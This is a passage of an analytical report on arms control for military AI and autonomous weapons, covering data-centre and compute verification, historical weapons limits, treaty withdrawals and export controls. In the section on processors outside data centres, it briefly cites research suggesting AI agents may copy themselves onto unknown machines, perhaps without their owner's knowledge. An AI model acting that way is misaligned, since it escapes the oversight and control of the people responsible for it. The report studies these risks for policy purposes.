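Whistleblowing would be riskier for soldiers than for employees of an AI company, because soldiers could face prosecution for revealing military secrets. An army could also limit knowledge of a breach to a few carefully chosen people. Of the six layers, only national intelligence can already be used against a military data centre without its owner's cooperation.

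An army might be more willing to let inspectors count its processors. The inspectors could track a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody was diverting chips to a secret site. The army would still have to disclose where its data centres were, which would give an enemy a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

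Inspectors might also find suspicious but inconclusive evidence. In extreme cases, the paper suggests, they could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI data centres during an investigation. An army that relied on those data centres for air defence could hardly agree to switch them off in a crisis.

### Processors outside data centres

Checks on data centres would not cover the small computers aboard drones, such as those recovered from Russian drones in Ukraine. An army with 200 such drones could obey a strict limit on data centres and still let every drone choose its own targets. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of autonomous targeting in the drones and their attacks.

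Larger agents may not need a data centre either, since the five processors in the illustration could fit in a command vehicle. Blycha and colleagues also cite Anthropic research from October 2026 which suggests that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, an agent could spread to machines that inspectors don't know about, perhaps without its owner's knowledge.

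### A compute limit for military AI alone

Fujimoto and Benz propose research into compute limits that would apply only to military AI. They hope these would be less contentious than general limits, which might hold back civilian research and business. They hypothesize that compute is more closely linked to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the link proved strong, states could build a shared system to monitor the compute used for military AI.

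The hypothesis is worth testing, but it may hold better for some of these uses than others. The link is probably weak for small drones, since their guidance software runs on cheap computers. It may be stronger for agents that plan campaigns, because more compute would let an army run more of them or compare more plans. Even a strong link would not help much if the compute needed to cause serious harm were too small to monitor.

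Military compute would also be hard to separate from civilian compute, because the same processors can run a company's customer service and an army's targeting software on the same day. To verify a military limit, inspectors would need to know what civilian data centres were doing, which could bring back the objections that the narrower limit was meant to avoid. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the overlap between civilian and military uses and the speed of software development may make military AI even harder to verify than biological weapons.

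A limit on processors in dedicated military data centres would be easier to check than a cap on the number of agents, and it might slow a peacetime build-up. But once a war began, a state could get around it by moving its agents to civilian data centres.

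## What made earlier limits on weapons hold or fail?

Inspectors could check drones and AI agents much less reliably than they once checked nuclear missiles. But some earlier limits held without inspectors, and others ended despite inspections. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe largely obeyed an uninspected ban on poison gas but abandoned equally binding rules on submarines.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer study behind their 2023 article, Scharre and Lamberth compared dozens of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to nuclear treaties. They wanted to know why a few worked when most arms races go on without any limits.

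### The conditions for success

When states decide whether to limit a weapon, its usefulness usually matters more to them than how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the countries that have them will not give them up because no other weapon serves the same purpose. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139. But a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and armies used it widely by the end of the twelfth century.

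A limit that states want must also be workable. It must be clear what the limit forbids, and armed forces must be able to obey it in battle. Each state also needs a way to check whether the others comply, though this can be a spy satellite instead of an inspector.

Limits are also more likely to hold when few states have to agree. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent with two states, 63 per cent with nine, and 13 per cent with 40, roughly the number that had armed drones by 2024. In practice the chances are not independent, because one state's breach gives the others a reason to break the agreement too.

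Scharre and Lamberth found that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. In wartime, states hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

These conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain, and the two researchers judged each case with hindsight. The conditions are more useful for finding the weak points of a proposed limit than for predicting whether it will last.

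### Submarines

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 made submarines follow the rules for surface warships, although a submarine depends on surprise and even a lightly armed merchant ship can sink it on the surface. Article 22, quoted in *Submarine and Place of Safety*, allowed a warship to sink a merchant ship only after putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless land or another ship was close enough for people to be safe in the existing sea and weather conditions.

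The signatories repeated the rule in a 1936 protocol, which Germany also joined, according to the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by the history site PHDN. The protocol had no inspectors, but a breach was hard to hide because victims could report it by radio and survivors could report it later.

Naval officers could see the problem in advance. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute noted that a submarine had to approach unseen and would then have only a few minutes to order the ship to stop. Even if the ship obeyed, the submarine had nowhere safe to put the ship's passengers, so it could not legally sink the ship.

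At the start of the Second World War, Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships, as it had in the First World War, and unarmed ships could radio a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks, Germany allowed its submarines to attack without warning any ship that was clearly hostile, sailed without lights near Britain or used its radio when stopped. All sides later dropped the limits entirely. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

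After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol. According to the judgment, reproduced by PHDN, the judges did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because Britain and the United States had acted similarly. Britain had ordered its forces to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had fought the same kind of submarine war in the Pacific.

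The Swedish legal database lagen.nu lists the *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* as still in force, with 53 parties. The protocol was binding, widely accepted and fairly clear, but obeying it meant giving up a submarine's main advantage and putting its crew in danger.

A complete ban on submarines might have been easier to keep. Britain proposed one at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, but France and others replied that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the vessels themselves.

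### Bombing cities

Attempts to protect cities from bombing also restricted how the weapon was used without banning it. In 1907, states agreed not to bombard "undefended" towns by any means. Rules drafted in 1923 but never adopted would have banned attacks meant to terrorise civilians but allowed some bombing of civilian areas near the front. In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities.

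Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was a lawful target because it had defences. Poland could do little to retaliate. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which had a large bomber force, and ordered his air force not to start an air war there.

Britain also held back at first. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began bombing railways, oil plants and factories in Germany that month. These were military targets, but the bombs were so inaccurate that many hit the surrounding cities. The stray German raid on London that August, and Britain's retaliation against Berlin, ended the remaining restraint. The Royal Air Force estimated that the war destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than 20 German cities.

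Anyone could see where a bomb had fallen, but the enemy could not tell whether a crew that hit a house had aimed at it or had missed a railway. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that neither government chose to start bombing civilians. Each believed it was retaliating against the other, and the rule had no clear line at which they could stop.

### Poison gas

The ban on gas eventually had a clearer line, but the first attempt failed. In 1899, states banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters that they opened by hand. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France responded by using gas too. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the dead.

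The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning any use of chemical weapons in war. It did not ban owning them or provide for inspections, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used any of it in battle, but Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers, and Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

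The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the rule "no gas" worked because it was simple enough for enemies to settle on without negotiating. A "some gas" rule would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Gas was also easier for governments to control than bombing, because they could keep it in central stores, whereas every bomber crew decided when to release its bombs.

But the treaty was probably not the main reason for the restraint. The First World War had shown that gas did little against troops with masks, so using it would have brought retaliation without much advantage. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, mainly against occupied ports, where dock workers had no protection. This suggests some governments would have broken the ban if desperate enough.

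Later users of chemical weapons mostly attacked people who could not retaliate. Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s, and Syria's government used them against its own population. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s was an exception, since both sides used them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession and sending inspectors. By 2022, inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stockpiles. However, they can only verify the destruction of weapons that a state declares or that they find themselves. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed that all 27 of its production facilities had been destroyed, but in September 2024 they still could not call its declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology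 in Military Domain*.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Although the ban has no inspectors and many armies could build such a weapon, none is known to have fielded one. The ban succeeded partly because it is narrow. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a soldier temporarily, for much the same purpose. The ban also came before any army depended on the weapon.

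The laser ban is weak evidence that armies will give up something they want. Campaigners could still use it as a model for autonomous weapons, because it also dealt with a new technology and came from the same forum. However, whether the ban covers a weapon depends on what its designers intended, while the CCW group defines autonomous weapons by what they can do.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers much more, since it bans developing, producing and storing these weapons, but it has no inspectors either. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. As it joined the convention, the Soviet Union was secretly building a second, more advanced biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s.

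Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention among the most successful bans, because such weapons have hardly appeared in war. But it failed as a ban on possession for about 20 years in one of the two most powerful states in the world. Laboratories, factories and a large staff did not expose the programme, and a government hiding target-selection software would need far fewer facilities and people.

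### Missiles that inspectors could count

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited what each side could own in peacetime rather than how it could fight. Their rules were complicated, but only two states had to agree on them. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze construction of long-range missile launchers, and because missiles are large, each side was able to check the other with its own satellites.

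The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. A ban on the nuclear versions alone would have been harder to check, because a missile looks the same from outside whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. The treaty held until Russia tested a forbidden missile. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019.

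New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side's inspectors could visit the other's bases until the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. The inspections never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not allow American inspections because of what Washington and its NATO allies were doing.

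Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia also stopped exchanging the data the treaty required, but that both countries said they still observed the numerical limits. The limits may have lasted longer than the inspections because each side could still watch the other by satellite and neither could build hundreds of missiles quickly.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Donald Trump ignored the offer and said that a new treaty should include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, though it has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. A new agreement would now need at least three states instead of two, and Russia also wants to include Britain and France.

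On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that there was still no agreed successor to New START that included China.

### How often states agree to be checked

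Inspected treaties like New START are unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using an Uppsala University database. They grouped the agreements by type of oversight: those that an independent body verifies, those under which states report on themselves, those that only let states raise concerns, and those with no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight.

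States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues attribute the high number in the 1990s to a rare mix of trust and shared vulnerability at the end of the Cold War. They also note that major powers blocked a protocol in 2001 that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and say the same powers now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

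The analysis was produced in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so its classification probably needs checking. It lists the SALT agreements among those with independent inspection, whereas Scharre and Lamberth write that each side relied on its own intelligence. The drop after the 1990s is too large for a few such errors to explain, but the count does not measure whether verified agreements lasted longer or states obeyed them more often. The 1925 gas ban would score badly on oversight, although it held better in the Second World War than most limits did.

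### Rating four limits on autonomy

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's conditions to four proposed limits, listed from least to most promising. The ratings are rough judgments based on the historical cases and on what armies can do in late 2026.

| Limit | Military value given up | Clarity of the line | Ease of obeying it in war | Visibility to other states | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
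| Cap on swarm size | High | Poor | Moderate | Partial | Dozens |
| Human approval of each attack | High under jamming, otherwise moderate | Fair | Poor under jamming | Poor | Dozens |
| Ban on targeting people | Moderate | Good, with some hard cases | Good | Poor before an attack, better afterwards | Dozens |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Low | Good for the launch itself | Good | Very poor | Nine |

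New START and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 both limited numbers, so at first sight they are encouraging precedents for a cap on swarm size. The Washington treaty fixed the total tonnage of large warships for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Together with a later treaty, it limited the five navies for 14 years, until Japan refused to renew it.

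Small drones have none of these advantages. Armies build them quickly and in huge numbers, and software could link several permitted groups into a larger swarm without outsiders being able to prove it. States also have no natural reason to set the limit at 50 instead of 60, so a state that saw its enemy fly 60 might raise its own limit. A cap would be easier to keep for large robotic ships or aircraft, since states own far fewer of them.

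A rule that a person must approve each attack resembles the submarine rules. Both let armed forces keep the weapon but restrict how they use it, and an enemy can exploit the restriction. Submarines that surfaced to give a warning were exposed to the merchant ship's guns. Waiting for approval similarly makes a drone vulnerable to jamming. If the enemy jams every link, the army must either lose its drones or break the rule. Germany's submarine commanders faced a similar choice in 1939.

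Fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance give armies more ways to obey this rule than submarine crews had, so it could hold in a war fought mostly at short range. It would be much harder to follow over longer distances, as in a war over Taiwan.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more like the successful bans. Many people find the idea of a machine hunting humans horrible in itself, and "no people" is almost as simple as "no gas". Like the ban on blinding lasers, it would leave armies a substitute, because they could still attack soldiers with drones if a person chose each target. In an earlier Brookings commentary, *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Kallenborn suggested a narrow treaty of this kind, modelled on the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which does not cover anti-vehicle mines. He argued that military powers might accept it more easily if it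 separated the weapons they fear losing from those that most endanger civilians.

A ban on weapons that target people would still need careful drafting. At Ypres, Germany released gas from canisters to get around a definition that covered only one method. An army might similarly program its drones to target motorcycles, since a motorcycle at the front in Ukraine usually carries a soldier. The ban would also come later in the weapons' development than the laser ban did, because South Korea already has sentry guns that can target people and Ukraine may have tested drones that hunt soldiers.

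The main weakness of this comparison with gas is that a breach by drones would be harder to recognise. A gas attack was unmistakable, so each side knew at once whether the other had broken the ban. After a drone attack, investigators would have to recover and read the drone's computer to establish whether it had broken the limits. Until then, rumours of a breach could start a cycle of retaliation, much as the wrong death toll from Rotterdam may have hardened opinion in Britain.

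A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons does best on every condition except visibility. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders give up little by keeping the launch decision themselves. Several governments have already accepted the principle of human control. Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024, and the official Chinese summary of their meeting repeated the point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

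These governments are less willing to accept an international rule. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that all the nuclear-armed states voted against the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution or abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but he announced no specific limit.

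The line is also less clear before the launch itself. A president might have six minutes to respond to a warning, with software reporting an attack and recommending a reply. The president would still formally make the decision, but might have little chance to question the report or the recommendation. A ban on launches by AI would not cover that software.

Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe whether a state was obeying limits on AI in nuclear command. This matters less than it would for drones, because a government fears a launch by mistake and would want to keep the limit even if others cheated. But a government that expected a surprise attack to kill its leaders might secretly let software order the retaliation.

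## How have weapons treaties dealt with states that refuse to join or that leave?

Most limits on autonomous weapons would need dozens of states to accept them, and Russia and the United States may well refuse. Some earlier treaties protected their members by releasing them from a limit when an enemy or rival ignored it. The bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) instead bind their members whatever other states do, and supporters hope that stigma will eventually restrain non-members too. Most members have kept both bans, but five states that border Russia have left the landmine treaty since December 2025, and Ukraine has broken it.

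### The right to retaliate with gas

Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which covers gas and biological weapons, kept the right to retaliate through a reservation, a statement limiting what a state agrees to. Under the common form quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a state was "bound by the Protocol only in relation to States that have ratified it" or joined it later. It would also stop being bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban.

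A country that stayed out therefore had no protection, and one that joined could lose its protection by using gas. If Germany had gassed British troops in the Second World War, Britain could have used gas against both Germany and its ally Italy without breaking the protocol.

Britain and the Soviet Union made both reservations, according to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*. The United States did not ratify until 1975 and kept only the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. It therefore gave up biological weapons even in response to a biological attack. NTI, an American security organisation, concludes that the reservations turned the protocol into an agreement not to use these weapons first.

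A state that wants to retaliate with gas has to keep a stock of it. The later bans on biological and chemical weapons prohibit possession, so they could not preserve the right to retaliate. Their members promise "never under any circumstances" to have the weapons, even if an enemy uses them. The Trench notes that most parties to the 1925 protocol have since withdrawn their reservations.

### Bigger battleships

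The London Naval Treaty of March 1936 addressed peacetime warship building by rival states. The United States, France and Britain signed it, but Japan and Italy did not. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, with a separate escape clause for each limit.

The limit on guns would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any of the five powers in the Washington treaty of 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Under Article 25, if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the tonnage limit, each member could exceed the limit too, "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary" for national security. The member first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, discuss with them how to keep the increase small,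 and wait three months.

In 1938 the treaty's members jointly raised its battleship limit to 45,000 tons instead of abandoning it, according to *Second London Naval Treaty*, an online history. Their ships would still have been smaller than the battleships of more than 60,000 tons that Japan was secretly building. The treaty lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

Article 25 also did not require members to prove a breach. Japan had not promised to obey the limit, so they needed only to conclude that it was building larger ships. Navy General Board, a naval history website, notes that accusing Japan of cheating would have required solid evidence, which the democracies did not have.

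Article 24 let a member at war suspend "any or all of the obligations" if its naval defence required this. The other members could then do the same. The drafters meant the treaty to prevent an arms race and did not expect it to restrain anyone in a war.

### When a treaty starts and how a state leaves

A government can also avoid being bound before its rivals if the treaty takes effect only once they have ratified it. The 1936 treaty could not take effect until all its signatories had ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. If a treaty on autonomous weapons required ratification by the United States, Russia and China, no other state would be bound before them, but any of the three could block it, as they can in the CCW.

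The landmine treaty required ratification by any 40 states, so no single state could hold it up, and it took effect in 1999. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). This is the opposite of the 1936 rule. A member cannot drop the ban when it most wants the weapon, even if its enemy never accepted the ban.

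### Two bans without the largest military powers

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither ban. The table gives both treaties' records, mainly from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The figures for destroyed cluster munitions come from Mines Action Canada, a campaign group.

| | Antipersonnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
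|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million bomblets |
| Members confirmed to have used the weapon in the latest reporting period | Ukraine | None |
| Outsiders that used it in that period | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Outsiders that make it or have kept the option | 15 | 18 |
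| Members that have left | 5 | 1 |

The cluster-munitions treaty has the better record among its members. No member is confirmed to have used the weapon since states adopted the text in 2008. This may be partly because governments that expected to need cluster munitions had a good reason not to join.

Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25,000 people a year when the landmine treaty took effect and 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo. Mine clearance and the end of several wars probably account for much of that fall. By 2025 the number had risen to at least 6,929, with half of the casualties in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the treaty.

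### Effects on outsiders

The United States is the most promising example of a state that changed its behaviour without joining the treaties. It has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines* reports that in 2022 President Joe Biden adopted many of the landmine treaty's provisions everywhere except the Korean Peninsula.

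But the treaties cannot explain all of this restraint. US forces have not used antipersonnel mines widely since the Gulf War of 1991, six years before the landmine treaty. In 2024, Biden approved sending these mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine had joined the treaty and promised not to acquire them.

The evidence on production is even weaker. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and UN News (2025) reports that all except Argentina are now members of the ban. The ban therefore seems to have ended production mainly in states that accepted it. Israel, which has not joined, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States.

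Trade in cluster munitions also continues. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports evidence that North Korea has supplied them to Russia, and the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send them to Ukraine.

Much of this information comes from organisations that campaign for the bans. Their counts of member states and destroyed stocks are fairly easy to check, but these organisations have an interest in crediting stigma when a state outside the treaties shows restraint.

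Ukraine joined the landmine treaty but not the one on cluster munitions, and it has used both weapons in its war with Russia. Russia joined neither treaty and has used both weapons extensively. Último Segundo reports that Ukraine has laid far fewer mines than Russia. The treaty may have contributed to that, since Ukraine had destroyed part of its stock, but it did not stop Ukraine from using mines when it was fighting for survival.

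### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster-munitions treaty, on 6 March 2025. The first withdrawals from the landmine treaty followed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*.

All five said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made them less secure. The Polish government argued that obeying humanitarian limits that Russia ignored created a dangerous military imbalance. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that a war would bring mines to Polish soil in any case, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. She added that Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million antipersonnel mines.

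That figure is doubtful. It would mean that Ukraine had broken the treaty on a huge scale three years before it announced any suspension, and a Washington Post report, carried by the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, put Ukraine's use at tens of thousands of mines. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* reports that Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said nobody had presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops.

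Among the withdrawing states, Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million landmines, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to make one million, starting in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The five states that left made up only 3 per cent of the treaty's membership, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. But of the six European NATO members that have a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed in the treaty. Most of the remaining members have not had to choose between the ban and a weapon their generals wanted against a likely invader.

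Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the conflict. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine could not remain bound by conditions that did not restrict its enemy. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty does not allow suspension, least of all in wartime, and still binds Ukraine. Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped types.

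The wartime rule may have made the other withdrawals more likely. A government that fears an invasion can leave within six months if it acts in peacetime, but not after the attack, so it has a reason to leave early even if no war ever comes. Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt told the German broadcaster DW that the withdrawals set a dangerous precedent, because other members could do the same in an equally extreme situation.

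### American landmine policy in 2026

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it could loosen its landmine policy by memo. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), cancelled Biden's limits on landmines and ordered a new policy within 90 days. Under the memo's interim rules, commanders may authorise landmines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need to inform Hegseth only afterwards (Department of War, 2025).

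The rules still prohibit mines that stay active indefinitely. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has accepted, sets a 30-day self-destruction limit, and the rules extend that limit to mines that soldiers lay by hand. Ordnance experts warn that mines designed to switch themselves off often fail to, according to The Washington Post.

The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what the current policy was, and whether US aircraft had scattered mines near Iranian villages in March. Photographs showed American anti-vehicle mines. The landmine treaty does not cover these, but the system that drops them can also carry antipersonnel mines.

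### A treaty among willing states

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster-munitions treaty, if the CCW fails to produce a binding instrument in 2028. Wan and colleagues recommend this approach. In the Oslo Process, states had to accept the goal before they could join the talks, which had a two-year deadline. Negotiators could vote, so no single state had a veto, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The treaty did not bind the United States, Russia or China, but Wan and colleagues argue that it made using cluster munitions more damaging to a state's reputation.

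Such a treaty would probably restrain most of its members and make it harder for their arms companies to develop forbidden weapons. It would also give campaigners a definite rule to cite against states that haven't joined. These benefits matter, especially if the main worry is that autonomous weapons will spread to many more armies and police forces.

The treaty would benefit a member less if it bordered a hostile state that hadn't joined. Drones matter more to Ukraine's defence than landmines do, so a ban that seriously weakened its drones would be even harder to keep than the landmine ban. A narrow ban on weapons that target people might survive, because members would give up less.

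Autonomous weapons might also carry less stigma than landmines. Landmines injure children decades after a war, and anyone can see what caused the injury. A victim of an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a victim of a piloted one, so campaigners might struggle to show how many people the forbidden weapons had killed. Members also could not demonstrate good faith by destroying a stockpile, since the forbidden part would often be software.

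A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could load new software onto its drones the same day. Finland, by contrast, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 but does not expect to produce mines until 2028, which gives its neighbours time to respond. But a threatened government might see less need to leave an autonomous weapons treaty early if it could rearm within a day, provided that the treaty let it do so once it was attacked.

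American mine policy suggests that a weaker agreement that includes the major powers can sometimes achieve more than a stronger one without them. The United States rejects the landmine ban but accepts the 1996 protocol's rules on self-destruction. A CCW protocol requiring drones to shut themselves off after a set time might affect American weapons more than a ban the United States refused to sign. States could have both a protocol and a ban, as they do for mines, though those that joined a separate ban treaty might then put less effort into the CCW talks.

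### A reciprocity clause for drones

A treaty among willing states could borrow from both the 1925 reservations and the 1936 naval treaty. Its members could promise that a person will approve every target. If an enemy's drones started choosing their own targets, a member could let its drones do so too, but only against that enemy and only until the enemy stopped. The member would first have to tell the other members what it planned and show them its evidence. Its release from the promise could also be partial, as in 1936, so that its drones could choose vehicles but never people.

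A member with this right, like a state that keeps target-selecting software in reserve, would spend less time at a disadvantage, and its enemy would gain less from breaking the limit. But as with gas, the threat to retaliate would be credible only if the member already had the weapon. The treaty would therefore have to let members store software that also makes cheating easier.

The clause would also need a reliable way to establish who broke the rule first. Suppose country A sees a drone from country B hit a lorry, concludes that software chose the target, and lets its own drones select targets in response. B insists that a pilot chose the lorry, and invokes the same clause against A. Both governments claim to be retaliating, much as Britain and Germany did when they bombed each other's cities. If investigators later find a pilot's order in B's records, both countries will already have abandoned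 the limit.

Even a small error rate could cause this. Suppose B makes 1,000 drone attacks a day, all with a pilot choosing the target, and A wrongly judges one in 1,000 to be autonomous. A then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm on the first day and is almost certain to have one within a week. If one finding were enough to release A from the limit, the limit would almost certainly end within that week, even though nobody had broken it.

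The treaty could require an independent body to confirm a breach, but that might take too long. The National reported in November 2026 that new mine use on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the landmine treaty, was still unconfirmed, even though investigators can dig up mines. The three-month wait of 1936 suited battleships, but in a drone war an army might lose a city in that time. If each government judged for itself, as in 1936, states would be released from the limit sooner, but a state that wanted to drop it could easily invent a reason.

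A compromise would put the burden of proof on the accused state. If it kept sealed records of its attacks, it would have perhaps a week to produce the relevant one, and refusing would release its enemy from the rule. This could work between members, but an outsider would not have agreed to keep such records. The treaty might therefore not apply to wars against outsiders, as under the Geneva reservations, and nobody would need to prove who broke the rule first. But such a treaty would not have restrained Ukraine against Russia, and it would protect civilians only in wars between two members.

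## Can limits be imposed on a state that rejects them?

If a state rejects limits on autonomous weapons, other states can still restrict the parts and computing power it buys, punish it and its suppliers, keep such weapons away from armed groups, and build better defences. These measures have not stopped Russia from making drones that can choose their own targets. Export controls have mostly changed where Russia buys parts, and punishment comes after the harm. Air defence stops many individual drones, but it is expensive and unreliable.

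### Foreign parts in Russian drones

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 39 countries have coordinated controls on exports to Russia, including microchips. The most systematic published evidence on how well the controls work comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that examines weapons recovered from war zones. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with CAR, gives CAR's findings on 20 Shahed-136 drones and Russian copies. Of the more than 1,400 parts whose brand investigators could identify, all but 15 came from companies outside Russia and Iran.

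At first, Russia could draw on parts it had bought before the war. Damien Spleeters, an investigator at Conflict Armament Research (CAR), said in December 2022 that these stocks were finite (Liboreiro, 2022, *Ukraine war*). But Russia was already replacing them. CAR says that in March 2023 its investigators first found parts made after the invasion.

Russia was still getting new Western parts in 2026. In August, Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered successor to the Shahed, and found nearly 100 foreign parts in it. Of the twelve parts with legible production dates, seven were made in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026).

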